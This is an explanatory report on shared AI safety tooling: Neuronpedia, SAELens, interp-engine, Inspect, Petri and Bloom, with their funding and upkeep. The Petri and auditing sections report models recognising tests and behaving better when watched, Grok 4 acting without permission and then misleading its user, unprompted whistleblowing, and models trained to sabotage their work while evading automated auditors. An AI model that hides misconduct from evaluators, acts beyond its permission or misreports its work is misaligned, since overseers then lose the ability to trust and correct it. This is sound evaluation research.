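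Lin and Chanin admit that many of the choices behind automatic labels are "vibes-based", including the wording of the prompt and which examples the model sees. Labelling with a frontier model is also expensive, and scoring costs even more. Decode has changed its labelling methods several times. In June 2025 it introduced shorter labels based on the top examples and the tokens a feature promotes, and by November it had relabelled many Gemma Scope features with a method designed for reasoning models.

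Decode has also tried using Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to label features. The NLA's verbalizer receives the feature's direction instead of an activation and describes it in English. This sometimes produces a reasonable label, though Lin and Chanin say they have no idea why it works. They also use the NLA to check existing labels by measuring how close its description is in meaning to the label. This only shows whether two models agree, and both could be wrong in the same way.

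Users can search more than 50 million features by the meaning of their labels, but a mislabelled feature won't appear in the results where it belongs. Users can also enter a text, which the site runs through the model to find the most active features, regardless of their labels. They can steer a model with any feature, at a strength they choose. Programs can do all of this through Neuronpedia's API, which has been available since March 2024.

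### Why Google's releases took months to appear in full

Google DeepMind paid to train the first Gemma Scope, but Decode needed donations to finish putting it online. Decode planned 40 million feature pages, each with a label, and had made about a fifth of them when it asked for money for computing on Manifund. Even at a tenth of a cent each, all the labels would cost $40,000, not counting GPUs. Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, had suggested the request and expected to fund at least part of it. When another funder called the application sparse, Lin replied that he had been unsure how much Google DeepMind would want him to reveal.

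The pages for Gemma 2 27B arrived in the November 2025 update, more than 15 months after Google released the SAEs. The delay was shorter for Gemma Scope 2. Google announced it in December 2025, and on 28 January Chanin and colleagues were still uploading pages and labels for some of the models. They expected to finish by 14 February.

The second release was a big job for such a small team. It has more than 64 million features across ten models, while the whole site had just over 60 million in March 2025. Researchers who could write code could download the weights from Hugging Face without waiting, so the delay mainly affected people who needed the labels or worked in a browser.

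Neuronpedia now holds more than five terabytes of data and runs more than 20 models live. In November 2026 it returned to its original subject, neurons, and announced pages for 8.6 million of them in nine models.

### SAELens

Researchers who want an SAE that nobody has released can train one with SAELens. The library also loads published SAEs, and Neuronpedia relies on it heavily. SAELens had about 1,000 stars in late 2025, according to Decode Research's GitHub page. Chanin does much of the maintenance, and four volunteers made a surge of contributions, according to Neuronpedia's July 2026 newsletter.

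SAELens supports several designs, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. One of the newer ones uses matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time. The toy SAE from the first section shows how it works on the activation $(3, 4, 1)$:

1. Compare the activation with every feature's direction. "French place name" matches best, with a value of 5, ahead of "place name" with 4, "French" with 3 and "inside brackets" with 1.
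2. Subtract the best match: $(3, 4, 1) - 5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0, 0, 1)$.
3. Compare the remainder with every direction. Only "inside brackets" still matches, with a value of 1, and subtracting it leaves nothing.

Keeping the two largest matches from step 1 would count the place name twice and give $(3, 8, 0)$. An ordinary SAE has to learn encoder rows that prevent this, whereas matching pursuit prevents it by subtraction. Matching pursuit takes longer, though, because its steps have to run one after another.

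With so many designs available, researchers need a way to compare them. They can't check an SAE's features against the true ones in a real model, because nobody knows what those are. In April 2026 Chanin added SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features. It builds activations from known directions, so researchers can train an SAE on them and see whether it finds those directions.

This can expose errors that a reconstruction score misses. Suppose the benchmark made $(3, 4, 1)$ from 3 units of "French", 4 of "place name" and 1 of "inside brackets". An SAE that combined the first two into a single "French place name" feature would reconstruct the activation perfectly with fewer features, but would miss two of the three real ones. Korznikov and colleagues found SAEs failing in a similar way on their own artificial data. However, if real models don't build activations by adding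 up a few separate directions, an SAE could do well on the benchmark and still describe a real model badly.

### interp-engine

In January 2026 Neuronpedia was using nnsight to run several of its larger models. Decode has since written its own software for this, interp-engine, which it released on 31 August. It runs on vLLM by default, as the UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens does, but it gives access to much more of the model. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) lists 34 standard hook points with the same names in every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The hook points also cover models with several residual streams instead of one.

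Speed matters because some jobs need an enormous number of activations. Goodfire, the interpretability company, gives the example of saving activations for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, this would take about a year of continuous computing. A 40-fold speedup would cut that to about nine days.

Lin reports a speedup of more than 40-fold over Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model. In a demonstration with the Jacobian lens on the same model, the speedup was about sevenfold, so it is likely to vary with the task. Transformers is also a slow baseline, since vLLM is much faster to begin with. Neither figure is a comparison with vLLM-Lens, the most similar tool.

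Decode checked the engine's activations on more than 50 models against those from Transformers and other interpretability libraries. The comparison revealed several errors in the other libraries, which Decode helped to fix. Lin doesn't name them. This is a good argument for having several independent libraries, despite the apparent waste, because a researcher who used only one of the faulty ones might never have noticed its errors. Decode has published the scripts so that others can repeat the checks, and plans to rerun them itself.

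Decode also has a strong reason to maintain interp-engine, because its own website depends on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reason to maintain most of the research code they release.

### Dictionaries from other groups

Neuronpedia hosts SAEs from many suppliers besides OpenAI and Google DeepMind:

| Supplier | Type of supplier | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Independent researcher at the time | GPT-2 Small |
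| Apollo Research, with Jordan Taylor | AI safety group | GPT-2 Small |
| OpenMOSS | University team (Fudan) | Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek R1 model based on it |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Alibaba (Qwen Scope) | Large developer | Qwen 3.5 2B, 9B and 27B |
| David Chanin, Adam Karvonen, Andy Arditi and Bartosz Cywiński | Decode and individual researchers | Various Gemma 4, Qwen, Olmo 3, Llama and gpt-oss models |

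Independent researchers released SAEs for this small model before the labs did. Bloom's set came out in February 2024, four months before OpenAI's TopK SAEs, and covered the residual stream at every layer. OpenAI's set covered more places in each layer.

Apollo's SAEs are trained to keep the model's final predictions the same when the reconstructed activation replaces the original, rather than to copy the activation as closely as possible. This training favours features that affect the output.

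Alibaba is the only large developer in this table. Like Google, it made SAEs for its own open-weight models. OpenMOSS and Goodfire made theirs for Meta's open-weight models.

Outsiders also train SAEs for models that developers haven't covered. Chanin did this for three of Google's Gemma 4 models, training one SAE for each. These three were among 14 new SAEs that Lin and Chanin listed in June. Six of the 14 came from Chanin, four from Karvonen, three from Alibaba and one from Cywiński.

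Each of the 14 covers a single layer, usually near the middle of the model. Together they have about 1 million features, less than a sixtieth of the number in Gemma Scope 2. Independent researchers can cover many models, but so far only Google has covered several models at every layer on this scale. The wider choice of models may be more useful for a project that needs one good SAE on a recent model, but tracing a computation from layer to layer requires coverage of every layer.

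### If Neuronpedia closed

Most of the research material would survive if Neuronpedia closed. The labs and other suppliers keep their own copies of the weights, and Neuronpedia stores many of Decode's models and SAEs on Hugging Face. Decode published the website's code in March 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, and offers its examples, labels and other data for download. A university could set up its own copy of Neuronpedia, and some groups may already have private ones.

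At $20 per terabyte a month, storing five terabytes of data would cost about $100 a month. Running the models would cost far more. If 20 models each needed one GPU at $3 an hour, the bill would be about $44,000 a month. This is a rough estimate, since small models could share a GPU and large ones would need several, but a volunteer couldn't easily pay that much.

Without that money, users would lose live steering, graph generation and NLA explanations, along with the API that other people's programs call. Published papers' links to features would stop working unless the new host kept the web address. People with enough skill and hardware could still run most of the tools directly. The loss would most affect students and researchers without GPUs, for whom the site is most useful.

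The staff would be harder to replace than the servers. In April 2026, the open-source index Ecosyste.ms still listed the main code under Lin's personal GitHub account, with 98 copies (forks) and 72 open issues. With that many copies, the code is unlikely to disappear, but probably few of their owners know the whole system. When Lin made the code public, he expected Decode to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations for some time, because outsiders would find the code hard to extend.

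A closure would also affect tools that don't run on the website. Decode maintains SAELens, circuit-tracer and interp-engine, so all three could lose paid maintenance at once, though SAELens and circuit-tracer have outside contributors who know the code. The labs would have to find another host for their demonstrations or build their own. Anthropic and Google could easily afford to build one, but a lab running its own site might be less willing than Decode to host its competitors' work.

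## Inspect and Petri, two tools for testing how models behave

Inspect and Petri give a model some text, and sometimes tools such as a command line, and then score what it does. Because they need only the model's replies, and not its activations as the tools on Neuronpedia do, they work on closed models such as Claude and Gemini as well as on open-weight ones, though users have to pay the developer for every call to a closed model.

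The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect in May 2024 as a general framework for writing and running tests. Anthropic released Petri, which runs on Inspect and uses one AI model to test another, in October 2025. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri and helps develop Inspect.

### A small test in Inspect

J.J. Allaire, who had earlier worked on the statistics program RStudio, created Inspect as an engineer at the institute. An Inspect test, or task, has three parts: a dataset of questions with target answers, one or more solvers that get an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks it. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, gives a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. The code is short because it only has to name the dataset, three of Inspect's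 ready-made solvers and a ready-made scorer.

In one of the questions, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The target answer is "pantry", because she moved it herself. (If the question were about Noah, the answer would be "bucket".) Inspect handles the question as follows:

1. The first solver adds an instruction to reason step by step.
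2. The second sends the question to the model and collects its answer.
3. The third asks the model to criticise that answer and improve it.
4. The scorer asks a language model whether the final answer agrees with "pantry". A simple text comparison could fail here, since the model might write a whole paragraph that mentions both the bucket and the pantry.

Inspect repeats this for every question and saves a log of each exchange, which researchers can read in a viewer. They can test another company's model by changing one name in the command.

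Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 such questions right. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

so the 95 per cent range is roughly 78 to 92 per cent, and a model that scored 88 on another 100 questions wouldn't be clearly better. The result also depends on the solvers. A model might do worse without the self-critique step, so two groups can get different scores from the same model and the same questions.

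### Sandboxes for tests with tools

Many safety tests involve agents, which are models that act through tools. In a typical hacking test, the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden string of text. Its commands should run somewhere other than the researcher's own machine.

Inspect can run a model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. UK AISI includes two sandbox options with the framework. One uses Docker, a program that runs software in separate containers. The other runs the code in the same file system as the test, and is only for tests that already run entirely inside another sandbox.

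In August 2025 UK AISI added a set of sandboxing plug-ins to Inspect, with advice on matching the level of isolation to the risk of each test. It uses all of the plug-ins in its own work.

### Who uses Inspect

More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests.

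Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, switched from its own framework to Inspect in November 2024 after a three-month trial. It had already run tens of thousands of test samples on the old framework. According to *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024), the group switched mainly because it didn't want to duplicate work on common problems such as secure sandboxes, and because converting its tests for partners who used other software had been painful. METR, another independent evaluator, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to Inspect itself.

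Other researchers have built more specialised tools on Inspect. *BenchMarker* (2026) checks multiple-choice tests for flaws, such as questions a model can answer through shortcuts. *EvalSense* (2026) helps people design tests for a particular field and check whether their scoring methods are reliable.

Anthropic uses Inspect through Petri, which it has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, used Inspect for the agent tests in its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), but its main platform was a different framework, OpenCompass. Inspect also supports models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which lets other people test those models but doesn't show that the labs use Inspect themselves.

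### Paying for the upkeep of Inspect Evals

The ready-made tests need more upkeep than you would expect from their number, because most began as research code that wasn't designed for a government to test models before release. Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, maintains the collection under contract to UK AISI. It launched the project with the institute and Canada's Vector Institute in November 2024.

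By September 2025 the collection had more than 90 tests, but funding had not grown with it. Arcadia Impact valued its work so far at about £110,000. It had asked the institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but budget limits and a new tax requirement left it with funding for 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer contributors and fix bugs promptly.

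Eight government staff, six British and two American, had just described their problems with the collection. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or nobody had noticed that models were cheating. A Hugging Face update had stopped some tests from working. Users who didn't trust a test had to check it themselves, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing it.

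Arcadia asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 to cover the gap and got it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000. Neel Nanda, who also funded work on TransformerLens and SAELens, gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over. Like TransformerLens, the project needed small private grants to keep its tests working, even though it had government backing.

### The Engineering Playbook

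In June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure around Inspect. UK AISI argues that every team that attempts serious testing has to build this from scratch and that few of them document it. The Playbook divides the work into five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect and the methods for writing repeatable tests |
| Isolate | Sandboxes suited to the risk of each test |
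| Connect | A controlled route to model providers, with records of use and cost |
| Run | Researchers' machines, data and computing |
| Scale | Supercomputers for running the largest open-weight models |

The guide links to open code where it exists, but readers will have to build the other parts themselves. It probably helps new government institutes most. A researcher who wants to run one test on one model can install Inspect and ignore the rest.

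### How a Petri audit works

A researcher using only Inspect to test whether a model would report its employer's crimes has to write the whole scenario, including the company's emails and the tools the model can use. This can take days, and the model may then do something the researcher hadn't planned for. Petri uses another model to do most of this work. It was developed by participants in a training programme called MATS and in Anthropic's similar Fellows programme, which also produced circuit-tracer.

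An audit involves three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. Anthropic used the whistleblowing question as a case study, and a run of it goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario in ordinary English. For example, the target should be an agent at a fictional company, with a routine job to do and evidence of wrongdoing deep in its files.
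2. The auditor makes a plan, writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions) and invents tools, such as one for opening documents and one for sending email.
3. The target starts the job and calls a tool. No documents exist, so the auditor writes whatever the tool should return.
4. The conversation continues, by default for up to 30 turns. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another.
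5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy.

If the target tries to email a regulator, it is only calling an invented tool, so nothing leaves the simulation. The current version has 38 scoring dimensions, and the judge must cite specific messages to justify each score. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, running all the built-in seeds typically takes a few hours and costs a fair amount in model provider fees. Providers may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

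### The first study

Anthropic launched Petri with a study of 14 models and 111 seeds. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and lower was better on the main measures. On overall misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15, very slightly better than GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o scored worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro also deceived users most, though its average score for this was only about 0.07.

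These averages depend heavily on the choice of seeds. Suppose only 10 of the 111 seeds give a model a reason to resist being shut down, and it scores 1 on those and 0 on the rest. Its average is 10/111, or 0.09. If researchers add 70 seeds on other subjects, the average falls to 10/181, or 0.06, although the model hasn't changed. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but a score of 0.07 doesn't mean that a model deceives 7 per cent of its users.

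The whistleblowing study was more informative because it changed one part of the scenario at a time. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 for attempts to report wrongdoing and GPT-5 about 0.25. Every model reported less when its instructions gave it less freedom to act, and GPT-5 fell below 0.05. Models also reported less when the company's leaders weren't involved.

Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic's researchers suggest that these models were partly following the pattern of a familiar kind of story instead of weighing the harm. This could affect any Petri result, because the auditor's scenarios are also stories.

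Anthropic calls the study "very provisional". The 111 seeds leave many situations untested, and an AI auditor can find only the problems it can provoke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often speculated that it was in a test, so its low score may partly reflect good behaviour under observation, which weakens the comparison between models.

### Models that notice the test

Version 2.0, released in January 2026, was largely an attempt to deal with this problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of clue that can reveal that a scenario is a test. Some are essential to the test, such as giving the model access to secrets or unusual authority. Others are mistakes in the simulation, such as a user who behaves oddly or tool results that contradict each other, and only these can be removed without changing the test.

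Anthropic's team rewrote many of the seeds to give the auditor more background, so that it had less to invent. It also added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if it looks implausible. To measure the effect, the team counted how often targets said they were being tested. Among Claude models, the median drop was:

| Change | Drop in stated awareness of the test |
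|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds only | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative drops, so a model with an awareness score of 0.30 would still score about 0.16 after a 47.3 per cent drop. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders suggests that Claude often does. The team expected the changes to reduce this unspoken awareness too but had no firm evidence that they did.

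As a side effect, the changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the more realistic scenarios often placed the temptation later and surrounded it with dull material, and that some models missed it. A low score can therefore mean that the model never noticed its chance to misbehave.

Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds on subjects such as collusion between AI models, for a total of 181. Anthropic tested newer models with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had three models from different companies judge every transcript, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. Using judges from different companies reduced the risk that one company's judge would favour its own models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for acting without permission and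 then misleading the user about what it had done.

### Dish and the limits of realism

The auditor has to make up everything the target sees, and mistakes are almost inevitable in a long simulation. Anthropic tried giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code to copy from. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, goes further with an add-on called Dish, which places the target inside a real coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agent supplies its own instructions and tools, but the auditor still plays the user and writes the tools' results.

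*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested Dish on 12 seeds about coding and 12 reworded versions of them. The researchers showed the target model a Petri transcript next to one from real use and asked which was real. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript half the time. With Dish, all five models tested chose the Petri transcript more often than without it, but still less than half the time. Dish hardly changed how often models said they were being tested.

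The study also tried a slower method, in which the target model criticises the auditor's draft messages and picks the most realistic one. This roughly halved stated awareness of being tested across the four target models. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models, which would be consistent with their having behaved better when they suspected a test, and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that the more realistic scenarios were also milder, so the fall doesn't show that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it believes a situation is real.

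For the same amount of computing, longer audits with more rollbacks found more bad behaviour but produced less realistic transcripts. Longer audits therefore suit researchers who want to find as many problems as possible. Realism matters more to those who want to use a good result as evidence that a model is safe.

### Bloom, for measuring one behaviour

Petri is designed to explore, so two audits with the same seed may go in quite different directions. In December 2025 Anthropic released a companion tool, Bloom, for measuring how often a particular behaviour occurs. It works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, invents many scenarios that might provoke it, and plays out each one with the target. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

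The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7:

$$\text{elicitation rate} = \frac{\text{conversations scoring 7 or more}}{\text{all conversations}}$$

If five conversations score 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, the rate is 60 per cent. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, running three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model. One was self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when choosing between options. The researchers say the four tests took only a few days to design and generate.

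To check that Bloom measures what it should, the team gave Claude models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with ordinary versions. Bloom separated the two for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the instructed one.

The team also scored 40 conversations by hand. Among the 11 judges tested, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the team's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same ordering. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the team had refined the judge's instructions while looking at mistakes by Claude models.

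The choice of model to run the conversations also affects the results. For a version of Claude meant to become steadily more cheerful, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about 6 points with one model running the conversations and about 1 point with GPT-5. A Bloom result is therefore hard to interpret without the full list of settings, which Gupta and colleagues ask people to publish with it.

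Petri depends on its auditor in the same way. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that Petri's results can change with the background material the auditor receives.

### Why people still need to read the transcripts

In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained three models to sabotage their work and had an auditing team examine them alongside harmless ones. Anthropic reports that its automated auditing agent, working alone, exposed only one of the three. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts.

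These saboteurs were overt, so a model that hid its aims well might be even harder to catch. The result supports using tools like Petri to produce and sort transcripts, but not relying on their scores to clear a model for release.

*AuditBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can uncover a model's hidden behaviours, uses Petri in roughly this way. It runs 106 of Petri's seeds three times on each model, producing about 318 transcripts, and gives the 50 strangest and most worrying to an investigating agent, which can read their summaries and open any of them in full.

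### Other test frameworks

EleutherAI maintains an earlier shared framework, lm-evaluation-harness, which mainly runs models through standard benchmarks so that researchers can compare their scores. Inspect is better suited to testing agents that use tools over many steps.

OpenAI released its own framework, Evals, in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, with a registry to which outsiders could add tests. This was more than a year before Inspect, so here too a frontier lab released a tool early. But when Apollo Research wanted a common standard, it chose Inspect, the government's framework, partly in the hope that other groups would do the same.

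Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce, helps researchers search and summarise large numbers of transcripts after a test, which is useful when an agent's run is too long for anyone to read in full. Meridian's Scout is a similar tool. In an appeal on Manifund, Transluce says that developers have used its systems to align models including Claude 4. It aims to raise $11 million for the year, more than the National Deep Inference Fabric's whole four-year grant.

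### The transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs

Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs in May 2026, with the release of version 3.0. Allaire, Inspect's creator, is a founder of Meridian. *A^2E* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, credits Inspect jointly to Meridian and UK AISI, so Meridian now has a role in both tools.

Anthropic says the move will keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry will see its results as neutral. It compares the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to the Linux Foundation. The concern about neutrality is reasonable because Anthropic's tool ranked Anthropic's newest model first in the first study, and a competitor could have dismissed the result on that basis alone, even if the test was fair.

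Meridian Labs now decides what goes into each release, working with UK AISI's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI models. It has published several updates since the transfer, and the changes it lists include better handling of rolled-back conversations and a way to store model replies for reuse. Anthropic declined to promise this kind of routine maintenance for HeadVis and the Jacobian lens.

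Much of Anthropic's influence on Petri remains because its researchers wrote most of the original seeds and scoring rules, which reflect their view of how a model should behave. The instructions for new users also show Claude models as both auditor and judge, though users can choose others. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, points out that open tools don't settle what counts as acceptable behaviour. For example, Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current models, but another group could reasonably want a model to report a serious crime.

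Meridian's independence also depends on who funds it. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Meridian's guide to Petri names the nonprofit's funders. If frontier labs paid for much of its work, they could influence which tests it maintained even without controlling the code.

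## How much of the shared infrastructure large developers supply

Frontier labs devised about half of the main shared tools and wrote their first versions. They also paid for the largest sets of trained components. But they maintain almost none of this work, and several of their releases run on libraries that independent groups built.

### Ten tools compared

In the computing column, "users" means that people pay for their own runs.

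| Layer | Tool | Method | Computing | First code | Upkeep now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, inspired by Anthropic's Garcon | Users | Nanda, working independently | Jonah Larson and volunteers |
| Access and hosting | nnsight and NDIF | Northeastern University | US government | Northeastern | NDIF's engineers |
| Trained artefacts | Gemma Scope 1 and 2 | Google DeepMind and independent researchers | Google | Google DeepMind | Little needed; Decode hosts the feature pages |
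| Trained artefacts | OpenAI's SAEs | OpenAI, adapting an academic rule | OpenAI | OpenAI | None on record after July 2024 |
| Trained artefacts | SAELens | Labs and independent researchers | Users | Joseph Bloom and colleagues | Decode and volunteers |
| Published methods | circuit-tracer | Anthropic, building on transcoder research | Google, for Gemma's transcoders | Anthropic Fellows | Michael Hanna and Decode |
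| Published methods | Anthropic's 2026 code | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None promised for HeadVis or the J-lens |
| Hosting | Neuronpedia | OpenAI, for the first labelling method | Decode's donors | Johnny Lin | Decode |
| Behavioural tests | Inspect | UK AISI | Users | UK AISI | UK AISI and Meridian Labs |
| Behavioural tests | Petri | Anthropic and its Fellows | Users | Anthropic and its Fellows | Meridian Labs |

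Labs invented five of the ten tools, wholly or in large part, and they also wrote the first code for those five if the Fellows count as part of Anthropic. Six of the tools need a lot of computing, and labs paid for it in four cases. Labs maintain at most one of the tools, the code for natural language autoencoders, which an Anthropic researcher apparently still looks after.

The fractions depend on what gets its own row. Splitting Anthropic's 2026 code into its three releases would raise the labs' share of first code from five in ten to seven in twelve. Adding nnterp, vLLM-Lens and Inspect Evals to the original ten would lower it to five in thirteen. The upkeep column hardly changes either way, so it is the firmest result.

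Ranking suppliers by cost gives a different order. Google and the US government are probably the two largest suppliers of interpretability tools, though UK AISI's spending on Inspect could also be large. The largest known grant is the US government's $9 million for NDIF. Google's costs are unclear, but an outsider would have paid $210,000 to $350,000 to train the first Gemma Scope and about $2.2 million a month to store the data for the second. Known grants to Decode total about $160,000, and those to TransformerLens' maintainers were smaller.

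### One Gemma 3 graph, from weights to web page

The layers come together when a student asks Neuronpedia for an attribution graph of one of Gemma 3's answers. This is how it worked when the feature launched in January 2026:

1. The student types a prompt into a page that Decode wrote, on a server that Decode pays for with donors' money.
2. The server loads Gemma 3. Google trained the model, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, hosts the files.
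3. Hugging Face's transformers library runs the model using PyTorch, on a graphics processor that probably comes from Nvidia.
4. nnsight gives circuit-tracer access to the activations. Chanin and colleagues list Gemma 3 among the models that Neuronpedia runs this way.
5. circuit-tracer loads Gemma Scope 2's transcoders. Google paid to train them, and Hanna supplied the files that make them work with the library.
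6. circuit-tracer calculates the links between features with Anthropic's method and removes the weakest ones.
7. The page draws the graph in a viewer based on Anthropic's and adds Decode's labels to the features.

These parts are all necessary, so how hard each would be to replace is a better measure of its supplier's contribution than a count of parts. Decode has since written its own engine, interp-engine, which can do much of what nnsight does. EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own version of circuit-tracer from Anthropic's description. Gemma 3 and its transcoders would be much harder to replace. Decode could switch to another company's open-weight model, but someone would then have to train transcoders for every layer of it.

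For this graph, Google supplied the parts that are hardest to replace. Independent groups did most of the work of connecting those parts, which took much less money but was necessary before anyone could use them in a browser. Anthropic contributed the method and published it in enough detail that outsiders could keep using it even if the company stopped working on it.

### Counting PyTorch and other general software

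Steps 2 and 3 use software and hardware that nobody made for safety research, and including them changes how much of the infrastructure large developers supply. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), a page on a site that rates software packages, lists 21 other packages that TransformerLens needs. Four come from Hugging Face, at least three from Google, and none from Anthropic or OpenAI. PyTorch, which does the arithmetic, began at Meta, which handed it to a foundation under the nonprofit Linux Foundation in 2022.

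A wider count greatly raises the share supplied by large technology companies, but it raises the three frontier labs' share much less. Google gains because it also made Gemma, and most of the rest of the increase goes to Meta, Hugging Face and Nvidia. An even wider count would include volunteers again, since PyTorch users mostly work in Python, which a nonprofit foundation looks after, and usually on Linux.

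Whether to include general software depends on the purpose of the count. Meta would have built PyTorch even if interpretability research didn't exist, so PyTorch isn't evidence of how much large developers do for safety research. But general software does matter for working out what could go wrong. In 2025, an update to Hugging Face's general software silently broke interpretability experiments, a risk that a list of only safety tools would have left out.

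### What the measures of use show

A simple count of tools gives a library with thousands of users the same weight as one with ten. Weighting each tool by its use would correct this, but the available measures of use are poor.

Downloads are the easiest figures to find. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, logs them. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the Linehaul project copies this log into a public database that several statistics sites use. The figure for Inspect below comes from pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026), the one for Inspect Evals from PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*, and the others from DepScope. Monthly figures are converted to weekly.

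| Package | Who maintains it | Downloads per week |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | About 860,000 |
| Inspect Scout | Meridian Labs | 138,000 |
| Inspect Evals | Arcadia Impact | About 106,000 |
| TransformerLens | Larson and volunteers | 19,000 |
| SAELens | Decode | 18,000 |
| nnsight | NDIF | 7,000 |

Inspect has about 45 times as many downloads as TransformerLens, but it almost certainly doesn't have 45 times as many users. Many of the downloads that pepy.tech counts come from automated systems that reinstall the software whenever they run a test. The most downloaded version of Inspect was an old one, which suggests that some of these systems are set to install a fixed version. Downloads also vary too much to reflect the number of users. Inspect had about 24 million downloads over the latest quarter but only 3.7 million in the last 30 days, which is nearly two-thirds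 below the average of about 10 million a month for the two months before.

Filtering the download log by installer helps only a little. In an older copy of the packaging guide *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, counting only downloads through pip, the standard installer, reduced the total for pytest, a popular testing tool, from 2.12 million to 1.83 million. Automated systems often use pip too, so the filtered count still includes many of their downloads, and it excludes those of people who use other installers. Larson moved TransformerLens' own development to one of these, uv, in 2026.

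One package can also inflate another's download count. DepScope's *sae-lens* lists TransformerLens as a dependency of SAELens, so a fresh installation of SAELens usually downloads both. The two have almost the same weekly total, so installations of SAELens could account for most of TransformerLens' downloads. The totals are also unreliable, since another DepScope record shows zero weekly downloads for the same version of SAELens.

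Comparisons over time are a bit more reliable, because at least some of these faults stay the same. SAELens had 16,800 downloads a month in spring 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*. About a year later, it had roughly 78,000 a month. The two figures come from different sources, but its use has probably grown.

Another measure is the number of projects that depend on a package. ecosyste.ms recorded none for Inspect when it had 1.9 million downloads a month. That count can't be right today, since DepScope's *inspect-scout* lists Inspect as a requirement, and Petri runs on it too. The count of more than 500 public repositories using TransformerLens is more believable because it came from a search of public code, not just published packages. Some of those repositories are from Meta, whose *llm-transparency-tool* uses TransformerLens to trace how information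 moves through a model, so large developers use independent tools as well as supplying their own.

Contributor counts are a poor guide to who does the work, because a person who fixed a spelling mistake counts the same as one who rewrote the library. Snyk's *transformer-lens* (2024) recorded 90 contributors in September 2024, but the library still depended on one main maintainer. Inspect has had more than 240 contributors. Lists of maintainers also go out of date. For example, PyPI's *SAE Lens* names Bloom, who now works at UK AISI, alongside David Chanin.

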